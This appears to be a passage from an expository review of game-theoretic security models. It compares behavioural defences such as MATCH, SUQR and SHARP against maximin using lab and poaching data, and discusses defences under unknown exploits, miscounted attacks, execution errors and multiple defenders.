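In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues tested MATCH against quantal response on a much larger scale in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. In their experiment, 363 people played 8,823 games with 104 sets of payoffs. The first four sets came from the earlier work on quantal response. The researchers chose the other 100 to range from games where the two methods recommended nearly the same coverage to games where their recommendations differed greatly. They set $\beta$ to 1 throughout, without trying to tune it.

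MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in two of the first four games, and the other two showed no significant difference. In the 100 new games, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and quantal response in 6. MATCH did at least as well in 98 of the 104 games, or 94 per cent, if the 54 games with no significant difference are counted in its favour. However, each of the new games had only 25 to 42 participants, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two methods were equally good.

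The main problem with quantal response was that it predicted people's choices badly. Statistical tests rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 new games. To find out whether a poor estimate of $\lambda$ was the cause, Pita and colleagues chose 15 games that MATCH had won, estimated $\lambda$ separately for each from the choices people had already made, and had 41 people play against both methods. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH still won eight of the games, the other seven had no clear winner, and the tests rejected the new predictions in all 15.

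This retest shows that tuning $\lambda$ was not enough to fix quantal response in the games where it had done badly. It does not show how a tuned version would have done in the other games, and the study did not include maximin. Even so, a defender with little data had good reason to prefer MATCH, which needed no estimate of $\lambda$ and took far less computing time.

### A better model reverses the ranking

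Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the idea that people choose better targets more often, but dropped the assumption that they judge a target by its expected payoff. In their model, subjective utility quantal response or SUQR, people add up the coverage, the reward and the penalty with a separate weight for each:

$$q_t(c)=\frac{e^{\,w_1c_t+w_2U_a^u(t)+w_3U_a^c(t)}}{\sum_s e^{\,w_1c_s+w_2U_a^u(s)+w_3U_a^c(s)}}.$$

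The choices of 33 people in ten games from the MATCH study gave weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. With these weights, ten percentage points more coverage make a target only 37 per cent as likely to be attacked, relative to the others. An extra point of reward offsets less than four percentage points of extra coverage. If people judged by expected payoff, it would offset about six at a target with a reward of 5, a penalty of −5 and coverage of 3/8. The participants therefore gave coverage more weight, relative to reward, than expected payoffs would justify.

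In 100 games from the MATCH study, SUQR's predictions passed the tests in 51 per cent of games and those of quantal response in 8 per cent. Adding weights for the defender's own reward and penalty lowered SUQR's figure to 44 per cent.

The researchers then compared a defence based on SUQR with MATCH. Altogether, 547 people played 11,102 games. Each comparison used 22 sets of payoffs, and the table counts only statistically significant differences as wins:

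| Participants and game | SUQR better | Unclear | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They chose somewhat more rationally than the online workers, with an estimated $\lambda$ of 0.91 instead of 0.77, but still far from perfectly. The SUQR defence had a higher average against them than the tailored defence in all 22 games, and the difference was significant in 19. Its lead over MATCH was narrower, perhaps partly because its weights came from online workers. Nguyen and colleagues had too little access to the experts to test new weights on them.

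More data helped in the larger game, where new weights fitted to 388 choices among 24 targets raised the number of wins from eight to eleven. But the amount of data does not explain why the ranking changed. SUQR's better description of the choices mattered more. Quantal response had lost to MATCH even after the researchers tuned it to each game, while SUQR won with weights from only 33 people.

The same description also improved MATCH. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the attacker's expected payoff in the sliding limit with SUQR's weighted sum, and used SUQR to choose $\beta$. Against this version, the original SUQR defence won five games, lost three and had no clear result in fourteen. Most of the SUQR defence's earlier advantage had therefore come from its model of how people choose. Once MATCH used the same model, it mattered much less whether the defender maximised her predicted average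 or limited her losses.

These experiments again did not include a maximin defence. Quantal response beat maximin in Yang and colleagues' seven games, and MATCH and then SUQR did better than quantal response. But the studies used different games and participants, so their results cannot be combined to rank maximin last or to estimate how often SUQR would beat it.

### Repeated games

SUQR's lead was less secure when people played repeatedly. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues had participants play poachers in a park with 25 cells and nine rangers. Each group played five rounds over several weeks, and the defender adjusted her coverage after each round. Each group started with 42 to 49 people, and an average of 38 finished.

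In the first round, the defender used maximin because she had no data. When the researchers estimated SUQR's weights from that round in two of the parks, the weight on coverage was positive and the weight on reward was negative. According to these estimates, poachers preferred areas with more patrols and fewer animals. A defender who believed the estimates would keep the rangers in the same nine cells all the time, since Kar and colleagues prove that a positive weight on coverage makes a fixed assignment optimal.

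The participants avoided the most heavily guarded cells and spread their attacks over those with moderate to very low coverage. A single weight on coverage doesn't capture this pattern. Kar and colleagues also argue that participants saw too few kinds of target in the early rounds. More choices among the same kinds of target would not have solved this. Maximin may make the problem worse, because it puts more rangers where there are more animals, which makes it hard to separate poachers' response to rangers from their response to animals.

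Their own model, SHARP, lets the response to coverage follow a curve. It also accounts for people returning to the kinds of places where they succeeded and avoiding those where they failed, and it gives less weight to early data. SHARP outperformed the versions of SUQR in every round, especially the early ones. Surprisingly, some simple models designed for single games did better than newer ones designed for repeated games. A follow-up, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), also found SHARP superior in experiments with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia.

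These experiments support modelling the attacker, but only with a model that accounts for how little the defender has seen. They compared that model only with other behavioural models, so they do not show how MATCH would have done over five rounds.

### Real poachers

Field data are a harder test because poachers are not told their payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues used rangers' records of 2,352 poaching attacks in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in 2012. They divided the park into 2,423 cells of one square kilometre, fitted each model to 80 per cent of the attacks and tested it on the rest.

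They scored the models by how well they ranked cells. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen cell with an attack as riskier than one without, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Quantal response | 0.67 |
| SUQR with coverage, animals and penalty | 0.67 |
| SUQR with distance added | 0.73 |

A model of perfectly rational poachers did extremely badly. COBRA's assumption that poachers choose equally among all cells within $\varepsilon$ of the best also did badly, though less so. It did not beat SUQR with distance at any value of $\varepsilon$.

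SUQR had a large advantage over quantal response in the laboratory, but it had none here until the researchers added the distance a poacher has to walk. The walk lowers his payoff from an attack, so the improvement came from modelling his payoffs better. The data are also limited, because rangers can record snares only where they patrol. The study tested predictions, so it does not show whether patrols based on SUQR would stop more poaching than patrols based on MATCH or maximin.

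### When the payoffs are also unknown

In the laboratory, the experimenters set the attacker's payoffs and gave them to quantal response, SUQR, COBRA and MATCH, which all use them in their formulas. Only maximin does not use them. The experiments therefore test how to defend against unknown behaviour more directly than how to defend against unknown intentions.

What people want is hard to separate completely from how they choose. Someone who takes a safe point instead of gambling for ten may have made a mistake, or may dislike risk. SUQR's weights reflect both, so a defender who estimates them learns something about what people want as well as how they choose. But she still starts with the correct reward and penalty for every target.

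If those are wrong, a limit on losses can help in a way the experiments did not test. Suppose the defender in the running example uses the MATCH coverages of 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, but a success at target 1 is actually worth 2 to the attacker instead of 1. He attacks there, and she gets 0.46, which is less than the 0.55 from maximin but more than the 0.33 from the tailored defence. She limited her loss from this attack in case he made it by mistake, but the limit also holds when he has a good reason to attack there. The quantal-response defence would give her 0.37, because it protects target 1 only as much as the predicted risk of an attack there seems to justify.

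## What does the defender still have to know?

The defender can compute a maximin defence without knowing the attacker's payoffs, but she still has to know where and how he can attack, what each outcome is worth to her, how many attacks to expect and whether her guards will follow the schedule. If she is wrong about any of these, she can get less than the guaranteed payoff, whatever the attacker wants.

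### Targets and methods missing from the list

Suppose the defender in the running example uses the maximin coverages of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 but has overlooked a fourth target, where stopping an attack is worth 1 to her and a successful attack leaves her with 0. No guard goes there, so she gets 0 if the attacker chooses it. If she had known about this target, she could have guaranteed herself 6/17, or about 0.35, with coverages of 6/17, 3/17, 2/17 and 6/17.

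Overlooking a method of attack can be even worse. If the attacker knows of a tunnel into target 1 that the guard can't watch, guarding that target makes no difference, and the defender can't guarantee more than 0 with any coverage. Similarly, a stadium with equal protection against a bomber, a truck and a plane may have none against a small drone.

The defender has to judge which attacks are possible. She can't just list every target she can imagine, because maximin could then waste protection on targets that no attacker wants.

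This is especially hard in computer security, where attackers may exploit software flaws that nobody else has found. Collins, Xu and Brown reviewed 80 papers in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) and found that the models typically require the defender to know everything the attacker can do. They accept this assumption when the attacker can use only publicly disclosed flaws, because commercial scanners can find those, but call it "fundamentally incompatible" with stealthy attacks.

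Collins and colleagues recommend giving the defender several possible lists of attacker actions and letting her learn from experience which one is right. This could help against repeated attacks, but it doesn't improve the maximin guarantee against a single attack, because the worst case over several lists is the same as the worst case over one combined list.

In *CyGym*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) use probabilities instead. They simulate an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw the defender doesn't yet know about. Both players know a probability distribution over all possible exploits, but only the attacker knows which one he has. The defender plans for the average over this distribution. Once the attacker uses the exploit, she adds it to her list of known attacks.

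Lanier and Vorobeychik based their simulated network on the attacks of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that has broken into American infrastructure since at least mid-2021. In one experiment, the attacker had one exploit that both sides knew about and one secret exploit. When he played his equilibrium strategy, the defender's average payoff was −32 if she played hers and −108 if she did nothing. It was −1,500 if she followed a fixed routine of weekly scans and monthly resets. She did almost as badly with this routine when nobody attacked, so the routine itself caused nearly all of the loss.

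Telling the defender about one of the possible secret exploits helped her most when there were few of them, because the attacker was then more likely to have that one.

The defender in this model still needs a list of exploits, although it includes possible exploits as well as known ones. An exploit missing from the list could defeat her plan, as the tunnel does. Her plan also maximises her average payoff, so it doesn't guarantee any particular payoff against the exploit the attacker actually has.

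### Errors in her own values

An error in the defender's own payoffs changes the maximin coverage directly. The following table shows what happens in the running example if she uses the usual maximin coverages and one of her own values is wrong:

| Her mistake | What her coverage really guarantees | What she could have guaranteed | Coverage she should have used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 |
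| Stopping an attack at target 1 is worth 0.5, not 1 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.71, 0.18, 0.12 |
| Stopping an attack at target 1 is worth 2, not 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.25 |
| A successful attack on target 3 gives her −2, not 0 | −1.09 | 0.35 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.47 |

If the defender overestimates the value of stopping an attack at target 1, her real guarantee is lower than she thinks. If she underestimates it, the guarantee still holds, but she wastes protection on that target. Overlooking the loss at target 3 harms her most, because the guard is away from that target nine times out of eleven.

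A defender who is unsure of her own values can plan with the lowest payoff she considers possible for each outcome. If the true payoffs are higher, her expected payoff from an attack cannot be lower than planned, so the guarantee still holds. For example, if a successful attack on target 3 might give her anything from −2 to 0, the coverages in the last row guarantee her 0.35 throughout that range.

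Many models use values with little evidence behind them. Collins and colleagues cite an influential model of intrusion detection in which raising an alarm costs the defender 1 and missing an attack costs her 5. With these numbers, she should raise an alarm if she thinks an attack is more than 20 per cent likely. If a missed attack really costs 50, that threshold falls to 2 per cent. Collins and colleagues note that she could measure her own costs, but that the attacker's costs and gains are much harder to measure.

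The defender's values also determine how much defence is worthwhile. In Lanier and Vorobeychik's simulation, security measures interrupted productive work, so the defender scanned for intruders less often as the value of that work rose. When the cost of the measures themselves was high enough, she stopped defending the network.

### How many attacks will come?

The maximin guarantee in the running example covers a single attack. De Nittis and Gatti (2018), in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, use the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, three of which were close together in place and time, to motivate a model with one patroller and an attacker who can strike repeatedly. An alarm tells the patroller which target is under attack, and she can save it if she arrives in time. The attacker may therefore use one attack to lure her away from another target.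 The game is zero-sum, so she knows what he wants, but she may not know how many attacks he can make.

Suppose two targets are worth 1 and 0.99, and the patroller has time to save only one. If she expects two attacks and the first is on the 0.99 target, she stays where she is to protect the other. If the second attack never comes, she has lost a target she could have saved.

Expecting too few attacks can be just as harmful. Suppose a nearby target is worth 1 and a distant one is worth 0.01. A patroller who expects only one attack responds to an alarm at the distant target. The attacker then strikes the nearby one, and the patroller saves 0.01 when she could have saved 1.

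De Nittis and Gatti use examples like these to show that miscounting by a single attack can reduce what the patroller saves to an arbitrarily small fraction of what she could have saved. They suggest measuring the difference between the two amounts instead. If no target is worth more than 1, the difference can be up to about 1 for each attack she miscounts, but it never exceeds the number of actual attacks.

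The patroller could also respond to alarms without a guess. If she ignores the first alarm, she saves nothing when there is only one attack. If she always responds to it, the attacker can lure her to a distant target and then strike all the targets she could have protected by staying. De Nittis and Gatti prove that no fixed rule can guarantee more than $1/(k-1)$ of what a fully informed patroller would save against $k$ attacks.

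With ten attacks, this limit is 11 per cent. A patroller who tosses a coin at each alarm to decide whether to respond can save about 22 per cent in the cases they examined. With 100 attacks, both figures are about 1 per cent. The coin calculation covers only one family of maps, so it does not guarantee the same share on other maps.

Bracken, Brooks and Falk (1987), in *Robust preallocated preferential defense*, look for a defence that works well over a range of attack sizes, though it need not be the best for any particular size. The defender assigns interceptors to identical targets in advance. The attacker knows how many interceptors the defender has but not where they are, and he chooses how many weapons to use within the range.

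For example, suppose there are two targets and two interceptors, each of which always stops one weapon. The defender can put one interceptor at each target, or put both at a target chosen at random:

| Probability of one interceptor at each target | Expected surviving targets, one weapon | Expected surviving targets, two weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

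Always separating the interceptors is best against one weapon, but an attacker with two can send both at the same target. Against two weapons, it is best to separate the interceptors with probability 1/3. A compromise probability of 0.6 saves 90 per cent of the best possible number of targets in both cases. The defender still has to know the range of weapon numbers she might face, because against four weapons the compromise saves only 0.4 targets on average, when she could have saved 0.67.

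### Guards who do not follow the schedule

A defender may compute the right coverage and then fail to deliver it, for example because a dog team has to leave its terminal for an urgent job. In the running example, suppose the coverage of each target may be up to 0.05 lower than planned. The maximin coverages then guarantee her only about 0.40 instead of 0.55, and the weak point is target 3, where she loses most from each missed attack. If she plans for this error with coverages of 0.51, 0.28 and 0.20, she can guarantee 0.46.

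The attacker may also misread the coverage, perhaps by mistaking a passing car for a patrol. This doesn't affect the maximin guarantee, which holds whichever target he chooses, but it can badly damage a tailored defence. In *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty*, Yin, Jain and colleagues introduced RECON, a method that allows for errors in both execution and observation.

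RECON takes the attacker's payoffs as known. The defender also sets a limit $\alpha$ on how far the actual coverage of a target may differ from the plan, and a limit $\beta$ on how far the attacker's estimate may differ from the actual coverage. RECON finds the coverage with the best worst-case payoff within these limits. Jain, Yin and colleagues, in *Addressing Execution and Observation Error in Security Games*, give results for a game with five targets and one guard:

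| Error in delivering the coverage, $\alpha$ | Error in observing it, $\beta$ | Defender's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0.02 | −0.49 |
| 0.02 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.70 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.31 |
| 1 | Any | −6.00 |

With $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, the attacker might believe anything about the coverage and attack any target, so the best defence is maximin. The defence tailored to this game is meant to give the defender −0.31, but it leaves four targets almost equally attractive to the attacker. Even a slight misreading of the coverage could lead him to attack the one that is worst for her, where she would get about −3.12, less than maximin guarantees.

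An error in delivering the coverage hurts the defender more than an equal error in observing it. Both can change the attacker's choice, but a delivery error also weakens the protection at the target he attacks. When $\alpha=1$, the guards might be anywhere, so planning is useless and the defender may get the worst payoff in the game. She can estimate $\alpha$ from her own duty records without knowing anything about the attacker.

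### Several defenders

So far, one defender has controlled all the guards. In practice, several agencies may protect the same city, each with its own guards and priorities. If two agencies each cover a target half the time without coordinating, their shifts sometimes overlap, and the target is covered only 75% of the time. By coordinating, they could cover it all the time.

In *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) explain why tiny changes in the attacker's payoffs can overturn the outcome of a game with several defenders. When the attacker is indifferent between targets, a single defender can usually get him to choose the one she prefers. Several defenders may each want him to choose a different target, so a change that helps one can hurt another.

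For example, suppose two agencies each protect a different target half the time. Each loses 10 if an attack on its target succeeds and nothing if the attacker chooses the other target. If he very slightly prefers the first target, the first agency loses 5 on average and the second loses nothing. The losses are reversed if he very slightly prefers the second. Each agency also has a reason to make its target slightly better protected than the other, so that he attacks the other one instead.

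Planning for the worst case isn't enough, because the worst attacker for one agency is the best for the other. In earlier work, each defender assumed that an attacker who was indifferent between targets would choose the one worst for her. But then different defenders plan for attacks on different targets, although only one attack will happen. Mutzari and colleagues argue that the defenders would be planning "as if they inhabit parallel universes" if each also assumed the worst about the attacker's payoffs.

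In their own model, the probability of an attack on each target changes smoothly with the attacker's expected payoffs, and he rarely chooses a target that is much worse for him than the best one. Quantal response is one example, but the model doesn't require a particular formula. A small error in his payoffs now changes the attack probabilities only slightly, so the defenders' expected payoffs no longer jump.

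Mutzari and colleagues prove that, if no defender can gain more than $\zeta$ by changing her own coverage, then errors of up to $\eta$ in the model raise this limit to at most

$$\zeta+b\,\eta,$$

where $b$ is a constant that depends on the game. They also give a fast method for finding such a set of defences. It makes one target slightly more attractive than the rest and arranges the coverage so that no defender can gain much by diverting the attack elsewhere.

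The theorem guarantees stability but not good protection, and its limit on how much the defender could gain by changing her coverage can be loose. In one example, where her payoffs lie between 0 and 3, the limit is 0.665 even though the example allows for errors of only 0.01. She must also start with a fairly accurate estimate of the attacker's payoffs, so she can't ignore what he wants.

If the defenders can form coalitions, there is always an arrangement that no group has much reason to leave, provided the remaining defenders can coordinate their retaliation. Without this coordination, a stable arrangement may not exist. In an example from Mutzari and colleagues, two pairs of defenders want different targets attacked. Either pair can break away and secure a payoff of at least 4 for each of its members, but no arrangement gives all four defenders that much.

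Defenders who agree on how to combine their losses into a single measure can avoid this problem by acting as one defender. They can use the maximin defence without knowing the attacker's payoffs, but it limits only their combined loss, and one of them may still bear most of it.
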